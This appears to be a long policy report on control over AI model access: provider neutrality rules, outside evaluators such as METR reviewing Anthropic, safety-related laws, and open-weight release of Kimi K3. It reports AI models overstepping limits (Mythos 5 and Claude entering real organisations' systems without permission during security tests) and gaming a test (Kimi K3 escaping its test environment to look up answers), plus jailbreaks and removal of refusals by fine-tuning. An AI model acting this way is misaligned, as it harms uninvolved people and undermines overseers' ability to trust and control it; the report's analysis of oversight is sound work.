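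Lowering a customer's rate limit, which caps how many requests it can send in a given time, is less conspicuous than cutting off access. If a provider halved a coding agent's limit, the agent's users would face delays or errors at busy times, and they would probably blame the agent. Higher prices and late access to new versions can do similar damage.

Retiring a model affects all its users at once. Businesses that built on it may have to rebuild connections to other software and repeat accuracy tests, though OpenAI's notice periods make this manageable for most.

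European law gives little help to a customer in Cursor's position. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that the EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider drops them.

### From innkeepers to telephone companies

The law has long limited some businesses' freedom to choose their customers. English courts have required innkeepers to take in travellers since at least the fourteenth century, because a traveller who reached a village at night might find no other inn. Common carriers, which offer to transport anyone's goods or messages, came under similar rules. The United States applied such rules to railroads in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and to telephone and telegraph companies in the Communications Act of 1934. Net neutrality, which the legal scholar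 Tim Wu proposed in 2003, extends the idea to internet providers, so that a cable company cannot slow down a video service that competes with its own.

Under this body of law, a duty to serve requires a supplier to accept every eligible customer on reasonable terms. A non-discrimination rule is narrower. It requires the supplier to treat similar customers alike, but the supplier may leave the business or refuse a whole class of customers for a good reason.

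Neither rule fits AI models perfectly. A company that OpenAI refuses can try Anthropic, Google or an open-weight model, whereas a traveller had only one inn. A model can also do part of a criminal's work, such as writing an attack program, while a telephone company only carries the criminal's words. This second difference is a good reason to give AI developers more freedom to refuse customers than telephone companies have.

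The first difference matters less than it seems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88 per cent of what businesses spent on model APIs in 2025, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite. Optimists expect developers to keep overtaking one another, so that none can exploit its customers for long. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that this could produce a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has market power for a few months after a big release. A few months without the best model could put a start-up with little cash out of business.

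### The neutrality proposal

In May 2026, Asad Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, put the case to a wider audience in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). Their proposal would bar developers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. A developer could not cut off a customer for competing with it in another area, slow down competitors while favouring its own applications, or use customers' data to copy their products.

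Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that models have become essential infrastructure. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of the start-up programme Y Combinator had built their businesses around AI from the beginning, and nearly all depended on the three leading developers. They object to Anthropic using its control of Claude to decide how well other coding agents can compete, but not to its selling Claude Code.

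They also noticed that SpaceX was likely to buy Cursor, and worried that Cursor would then favour Musk's models. Three months later, the threat to users' choice came instead from a rival developer, OpenAI, which prepared to withdraw its models from Cursor. A rule on model providers would cover OpenAI's decision, but not necessarily a decision by Cursor to stop offering OpenAI's models, because Cursor would be acting as the customer.

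Ramzanali and Rajan had already drafted sample legislation, which borrows its central phrase, "unjust or unreasonable discrimination", from the 1934 Act. The draft applies to "similarly situated" customers and covers rate limits, reliability and access to new versions as well as price. Providers could still charge more for faster service, but they would have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service and their rules for prioritizing requests.

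The draft is mostly a non-discrimination rule, so developers would keep much of their control. OpenAI could still retire GPT-5, because all customers would lose access at the same time. If courts read the law as covering only companies that offer models to outsiders, OpenAI could also avoid the rule by closing its API and selling only finished products. This risk is real, since staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are already debating whether to keep future models internal.

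### Bills and competition cases

AI developers in the United States have no general duty to serve. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products, and Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably have covered AI models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill from March 2026 that deals with AI models directly but concerns transparency about how companies build, train and deploy them. Customers would learn more about a model under the bill but would not gain a right to use it.

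Ramzanali and Rajan see three other routes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could write a rule under its power over unfair competition, though they expect the rule to end up in court. Courts could order neutral treatment as a remedy in antitrust cases, one developer at a time. Developers could adopt the principle voluntarily but have little incentive to.

The European Union has come closer. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that its Digital Markets Act already forbids the largest platforms to favour their own services or discriminate over access, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. The Commission has also used ordinary competition powers. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article credited to ChatGPT, reports that after Meta changed the terms for businesses that connect to WhatsApp, the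 Commission issued an interim order requiring Meta to restore access for rival AI assistants. The case concerns access to users rather than to a model, but the Commission issued the order before deciding whether Meta had broken the law. Windsurf would have needed a similar order within its five days.

### A customer who seeks help with an attack

A sensible rule must let a developer refuse someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers. Ramzanali and Rajan accept this and say a provider may turn away terrorists and criminal groups. Such customers are not in the same situation as lawful ones, so refusing them would not be unjust.

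The draft also contains an exception for security, but it is misworded. Read literally, it says that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against malicious activity. Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant that nothing prevents a provider from doing so. A legislature could easily correct this, and should, because a developer's lawyers would want a clear exception before the developer blocked a paying customer.

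Wrongly suspecting legitimate users is a harder problem, because security testers and criminals can send the same requests. Anthropic's separate levels of access for verified users would probably be lawful if it applied the same checks to everyone. But if it approved one testing firm and rejected another with the same credentials, the rejected firm would have a plausible claim, and someone would have to examine both applications to decide it.

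### A start-up that competes with its supplier

The proposal mainly targets refusals like the one Windsurf met. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have barred Anthropic from cutting off or slowing down Windsurf. This seems right while Windsurf was an independent company selling a coding agent. Anthropic objected to Windsurf's prospective owner, which had not yet bought it.

The answer would be less obvious after a purchase, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic in making models as well as in selling coding agents, and it might use Claude's answers for distillation. The phrase "competes in other areas" would protect a company that builds an application on Claude, but it is much less clear that it would protect one that uses Claude to build a replacement for Claude.

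A regulator could decide which restrictions to allow based on how customers use the model. Customers could sell any application and compare models freely, but developers could forbid them to train competing models on the answers. A ban that applied to every customer would not automatically be neutral, because a broad ban on "competing products" would burden only the developer's competitors.

OpenAI's decision on Cursor shows how motives can overlap. SpaceX makes rival models, but OpenAI's stated reason was that Musk's companies had broken contracts. The right question for a regulator is whether OpenAI would have dropped another customer with the same record. Few other customers have a comparable record, though, so a "similarly situated" test would not settle much.

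### A lawful customer during a shortage

Even under a duty to serve, a developer without enough computing power has to turn some requests away. The draft bars it from favouring its own products, or companies it has invested in, when it allocates its capacity.

Suppose a developer can handle 100 million requests an hour. Its own coding agent needs 60 million and outside customers need 80 million, for a total of 140 million. If both get the same share of what they need, that share is 100 ÷ 140, or about 71 per cent, and outside customers can send about 57 million requests. If the developer serves its own agent first, outside customers can send only 40 million, half of what they need. The rule should allow the proportional split and forbid the developer from serving its own agent first.

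As an example of such favouritism, Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation, which found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for advanced chips so that it could supply an AI developer it had partnered with.

But an unequal split can also be fair. A developer might reasonably put a hospital ahead of a game, or a customer with a three-year contract ahead of a new one. It might also charge more for guaranteed capacity, which the draft would generally allow but small customers might not be able to afford. Anthropic's "sustainable partnerships" could describe a legitimate preference for long-term customers or be a euphemism for excluding a rival's future subsidiary, and outsiders could not tell which without Anthropic's internal records on capacity.

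A traditional utility also has to plan for enough capacity to meet demand, and regulators usually let it charge enough to pay for the investment. The neutrality proposal has no equivalent, so it would entitle customers only to a fair place in the queue, which is less than a duty to serve would provide.

### Quick decisions and later appeals

Developers can fairly argue that they cannot wait for a regulator when making safety decisions. An attacker with a stolen API key can do a lot of damage in an afternoon, and a detailed explanation of the block would help the attacker avoid detection next time. If every refusal could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious legal department might leave a suspicious customer connected. OpenAI made a version of this argument about Cursor, writing that more capable models give it "a new level of accountability" for how people use them.

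A developer could publish its grounds for refusal and offer an appeal while keeping most of this speed. It could block an account at once, give the customer a short reason, and show the full evidence in confidence to an independent reviewer, who would have to decide within days. If the reason was commercial, however, the developer would have to keep serving the customer until the reviewer had decided. The sample legislation requires providers to publish their policies on refusing service, but it sets out no appeal and leaves open whether federal agencies, state attorneys general or customers would enforce it.

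The Cursor dispute supports the case for review. OpenAI was willing to supply its existing models for another 76 days and then extended the deadline, so a reviewer would have had time to hear both sides. OpenAI and SpaceX also agreed on protections that satisfied OpenAI without a cut-off. OpenAI could reply that SpaceX agreed only because it faced losing the models, and an appeal might have weakened that threat.

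Reviewers would also make mistakes. They would need enough technical skill to interpret a developer's logs, and wrongly restoring an attacker's access could do more harm than wrongly keeping a start-up waiting. The risk of such mistakes is a reason to let safety suspensions stand during an appeal, but a much weaker reason to let a developer make the final decision about a customer that competes with it.

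## Access for outside evaluators

Anyone who reviews a developer's decisions needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it. Outsiders can have three kinds of access. Access to use a model lets them do what a paying customer does. Access to study the model also lets them examine it under conditions that customers never get, such as with its safeguards switched off. Access to internal evidence lets them read the company's records, including training data, incident logs and unpublished risk assessments.

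### What each kind of access reveals

Ordinary use is enough for outsiders to find wrong answers, needless refusals and some ways around a model's safeguards, and to measure how capable a released model is. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, occasionally measures capabilities without the developer's involvement. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three such evaluations from 2025, all of Chinese models.

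A customer sees only the combined effect of a model and its safeguards. Someone who asks Fable for help with a dangerous virus will usually get an answer from an older model, so they learn little about what Fable itself can do. Customers also can't see how often other people's sessions go wrong or try a model that the company hasn't released.

Study access removes some of these limits. Evaluators may get a version of the model without safeguards, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or permission to train the model further and see what changes.

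Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a common security exercise, retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A Fable customer would probably not have seen this behaviour, because the classifiers would have stopped the task early. The people affected had not agreed to take part in a test, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

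Internal records can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own security tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems without permission. A request from METR helped uncover a fourth case in August, when Anthropic was collecting records for METR and came across a set that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged and found no other case as serious.

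### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed several of them in 2026 and saw material that the public could not.

In March METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, and METR lists five passages from it among the non-public evidence it received. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the public version.

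In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, adds that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment estimate on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".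 Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of that version would have concluded.

In its most thorough review, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

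METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, but it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

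A customer could have measured the test scores of released models, but not the developer's staff numbers or computing power. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether AI or a bigger budget caused the improvement.

METR also used this access to check what Anthropic told the public in August about the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

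The public and private versions of the report differed in how they described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but only someone who had seen both versions could know how close it was to being wrong.

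### Who decides what the public reads

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had most informed them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

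The terms of access have varied between reviews. In a pilot study early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public evidence METR could publish. The companies had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

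| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies | Internal models, their reasoning and other non-public evidence | Approve or withhold non-public evidence | Nothing important, except where noted |
| Review of misalignment risk, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
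| Assessment of research speed, November 5 | Interviews and internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but did not use it. It heavily used the lesser power it had over the November assessment, probably because METR had seen far more by then and there was more to hide. Deeper access may therefore leave an evaluator less able to prove what it knows, even though it knows more.

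Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Publishing details of how it speeds up research could help its competitors do the same, which could increase the risk that METR was studying. But only Anthropic decides which details are too risky to publish, and those details are also commercially valuable.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing frontier developers is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against settled standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until there are, Cotra wants the evidence to be public, because researchers cannot develop standards from judgments they cannot inspect. The November assessment supports this argument. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers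 and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts' opinions would be most useful when the evidence is this ambiguous. One compromise would be to show the full evidence in confidence to a second evaluator, who could at least say whether METR's reading was reasonable.

### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the AI industry to slow down. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step.

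Anthropic has since begun to keep the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR have company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools. The terms are better than those of the October review. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can still require it to redact some sensitive findings.

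Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

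Anthropic says independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money or operations. Its arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with that definition. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but believes pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, a leading supplier.

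### Whether an invited evaluator is independent

METR has a better claim to independence than Accenture. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for this work, although it accepts free use of their models. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

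METR criticised Anthropic in its October review despite their friendly ties. The objection that evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. At present, companies build the systems and decide whether to stop them, while evaluators can only check them and give warnings. The paper's test of independence is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

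Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three features missing from Anthropic's plan:

1. The bank cannot stop the supervisor's pay after a disagreement.
2. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows in advance what comes next.
3. The supervisor can finally act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

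All the developers would contribute to a fund, run by an independent body, that pays evaluators. An evaluator's concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone the company could not dismiss would be able to halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, and letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment.

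A company could agree to all this by contract, without waiting for a new law. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They therefore expect a lasting system to need legislation. But a supervisor with legal powers does not always use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and never took its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the paper's authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the record-keeping they recommend.

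An outside evaluator with the power to delay a dangerous model still could not make a company release a safe one or restore a customer's access. People worried mainly about losing access would gain little from that power and might wait longer for new models.

Speed is also a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. They treat the comparison as a warning that checks may be falling behind, not as a measure of safety. METR's verdict on automated research by the July 15 models came out on November 5, 113 days later. Anthropic had already updated Fable and Mythos in September, and did so again four days after the verdict. An evaluator with the power to stop a release would have had to reach a conclusion much sooner or hold back the new models in the meantime.

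### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, a month after Altman's commitment, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

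OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

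Both accounts may be partly true. A researcher could break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Whether that deserves dismissal depends on what the researcher shared and what the rule said. But if OpenAI's staff are unsure how much they may tell METR, they will probably tell it less. An evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and a right to publish, and still not hear about a problem well known to the company's engineers. Clear written rules on what employees may share with evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

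### What the law can require

Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. The law does not include outside evaluators among these recipients, so it does not clearly protect a researcher who takes a concern to an evaluator such as METR. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, though a developer that used none can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so.

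New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, cuts the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws give officials and the public more information, but neither gives outsiders access to the company.

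Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These developers will then be audited whether or not they invite outside evaluators. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can see and who pays them. Auditors will also face the difficulty Cotra describes unless researchers agree by 2028 on what a competent audit of a frontier model involves.

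The European Union has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the Union, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

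This answers much of the criticism of invited evaluators, because the developer neither chooses the experts nor sets the terms. The next article of the Act connects evaluation with enforcement by letting the Commission ask a developer, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. By contrast, the US scheme for officials to test models before release is formally voluntary. The EU's AI Office still has to state its reasons and may have to ask for information first, so its powers are better suited to investigating a known concern than to monitoring a model during training.

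For routine testing, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise evaluation teams "adequate access" to a model, including, "as appropriate", the version with the fewest safeguards. The code sets no measurable standard for either phrase and lets companies consider the model's security, so Anthropic could plausibly call a few weeks of API access adequate, while METR could plausibly argue that it needed the training records.

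### Researchers without an invitation

Outside researchers who test AI models without the developer's permission uncover many problems. In 2024 they risked losing their accounts or being sued, because developers' terms of service prohibited much of what safety testing involves.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue people who did research in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspended. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support.

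Neither promise became a general legal right. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety researchers from a law against breaking digital locks, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. Signatories to the European code of practice, published in July 2025, commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators follow certain rules. But this commitment covers only evaluators to whom the company has given access under its own criteria.

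The verified programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI opened for security testers in 2026 meet some of the same need, since an approved tester can do work that would once have led to a ban. But they cover only some fields, and the developer still decides who qualifies. A safe harbour would also have protected researchers the company would rather not approve, who are the most likely to look where it doesn't want them to. However, a graduate student with complete legal protection would still have seen only what a customer sees, and could not have found the five missing passages, the fourth break-in or the figure of 1.97.

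## How open-weight release gives up control

Researchers with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, test it, look inside it and publish the results without asking the developer. A business can build on the model without the risk of being cut off, as Windsurf was. But the developer permanently gives up much of its control over the model.

As of December 2026, the leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is an upgrade of Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on July 17, a month after US controls took Claude Fable and Mythos offline. Moonshot called K3 the world's largest open-weight system, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights.

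Moonshot had a practical reason to let others run K3. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that three days after unveiling the model, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

### Release in stages

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on October 23 that K3.1 Pro was available through the company's own apps and API, and promised the weights by November 4. Moonshot published them on November 4. For the twelve days in between, it was the only supplier and could monitor and refuse customers, just as Anthropic can with Claude.

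OpenAI took this approach over a much longer period in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so in February it published only the smallest version, which had about a twelfth as many parameters as the largest. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A staged release gives a developer time to learn how people use a model while it can still withhold something. Twelve days is a short time to learn this, though Moonshot had already had several months to watch how people used K3.

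Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot also removed material related to cyberattacks during training as a safety measure. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, so the upgrade is far better at hacking than its predecessor even after the cuts.

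### What the licence allows

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, subject to a few conditions:

1. Users must obey the law and include the licence with any copies they pass on.
2. A company that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the company and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million in total over any 12 months.
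3. A commercial product built on K3 must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

The second and third conditions do not apply to a company that uses K3 only internally. A bank, for example, could run K3 for its own staff without paying or telling Moonshot. Unlike Anthropic's terms, the licence does not ban competing products. It also has no clause that lets Moonshot cancel it at will.

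Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, writes that under the licence for the previous generation, K2, large companies only had to display the model's name. K3 added the rule for companies that sell access. K3.1 Pro has its own licence, according to its download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), so a business that upgrades has to check the terms again. Moonshot can change the conditions for each new model, but anyone who already has K3 can rely on the terms that came with it.

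A licence is useful against a large company that Moonshot can find and sue, but it does little against an anonymous criminal, who is unlikely to worry about breaking a contract.

### What it takes to run a copy

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and stores each as a four-bit number. There are eight bits in a byte, so the weights take up:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes = 500 gigabytes

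A common type of AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 500 gigabytes of weights need at least seven of them. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20 per cent more memory than its weights alone, partly because the system has to store the conversation so far. That brings the total to about 600 gigabytes, which requires eight processors.

K3 is much larger. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, so the weights would fill the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte processors. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters to produce each token, in this case about 104 billion. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

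One user reported on Moonshot AI's download page that K3 took 13 minutes to start on 16 newer processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. It produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and about 147 tokens a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests. Solaiman and colleagues give an early 2025 price of about $32,000 for this processor, so 16 would cost about $512,000 before servers and electricity.

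Buying hardware to run K3 is a poor way to save money. At 147 tokens a second, the system could produce about 12.7 million tokens a day. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, so the same output would have cost about $190 a day through its API. At that rate, the processors would take more than seven years to pay for themselves. This rough estimate leaves out Moonshot's charges for input, and the user expected higher speeds with more requests or newer processors. But a business that buys its own hardware for K3 is probably paying for privacy and secure access.

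Most customers will use an outside host instead. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day its weights came out, most at Moonshot's own prices. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day across all its models, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

Moonshot has some influence here because its licence requires a host of that size to get its agreement. If Moonshot refused, customers who could not afford half a million dollars of hardware would have to find a smaller host or one that already had an agreement. They have more choice than Claude's customers do, but they still depend on a host.

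### Modified copies and permanent ones

Anyone with the weights can train the model further. Fully retraining a very large model is expensive, but people can often get the change they want by training only a small set of extra weights. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, counted over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. A hospital can adapt a model to its own records, and a government can adapt one to a language that the developer ignored. The same methods can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, which the commentary concedes is sometimes trivially easy.

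Copying the model is easier still. K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on one large hard drive, and someone with a one-gigabit connection could download them in about three and a half hours.

If Moonshot discovered a dangerous flaw in K3.1 Pro, it could take down the files, warn users and publish a repaired version. But existing copies would keep working, and nobody would have to install the repair. Anthropic's repair after the June jailbreak of Fable, by contrast, applied to every user. Anthropic also found break-ins by Claude in records of its use, and nobody has similar records for K3. According to Constantin, K3 has misbehaved too, escaping from a closed test environment in August to look up a test's answers online.

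The developer still has some important powers after release:

| Decision | Before Moonshot published the weights | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Moonshot | Anyone with a copy and the hardware |
| Which filters and monitoring apply | Moonshot | Whoever runs the copy |
| What access costs | Moonshot | Each host |
| Whether to change the model | Moonshot | Each holder, for their own copy |
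| Whether to withdraw it | Moonshot | Each holder, for their own copy |
| Whether to reveal the training data | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| Whether to make a next version, and on what terms | Moonshot | Moonshot |

The last two powers matter because people who download K3.1 Pro can adapt it but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see everything that went into it. They depend on Moonshot or a competitor for anything substantially better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data, though a few publicly funded models, such as Switzerland's Apertus, do publish theirs.

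### How far behind open models are

A permanent copy is less valuable if the model is far behind the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured the gap on December 3 using an index that combines many tests into one score. Raschka defined each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

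K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and was about six months behind.

Other measurements give somewhat different answers:

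| Measurement | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model | 177 days |
| Mozilla, citing the research group Epoch AI's general index | About 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

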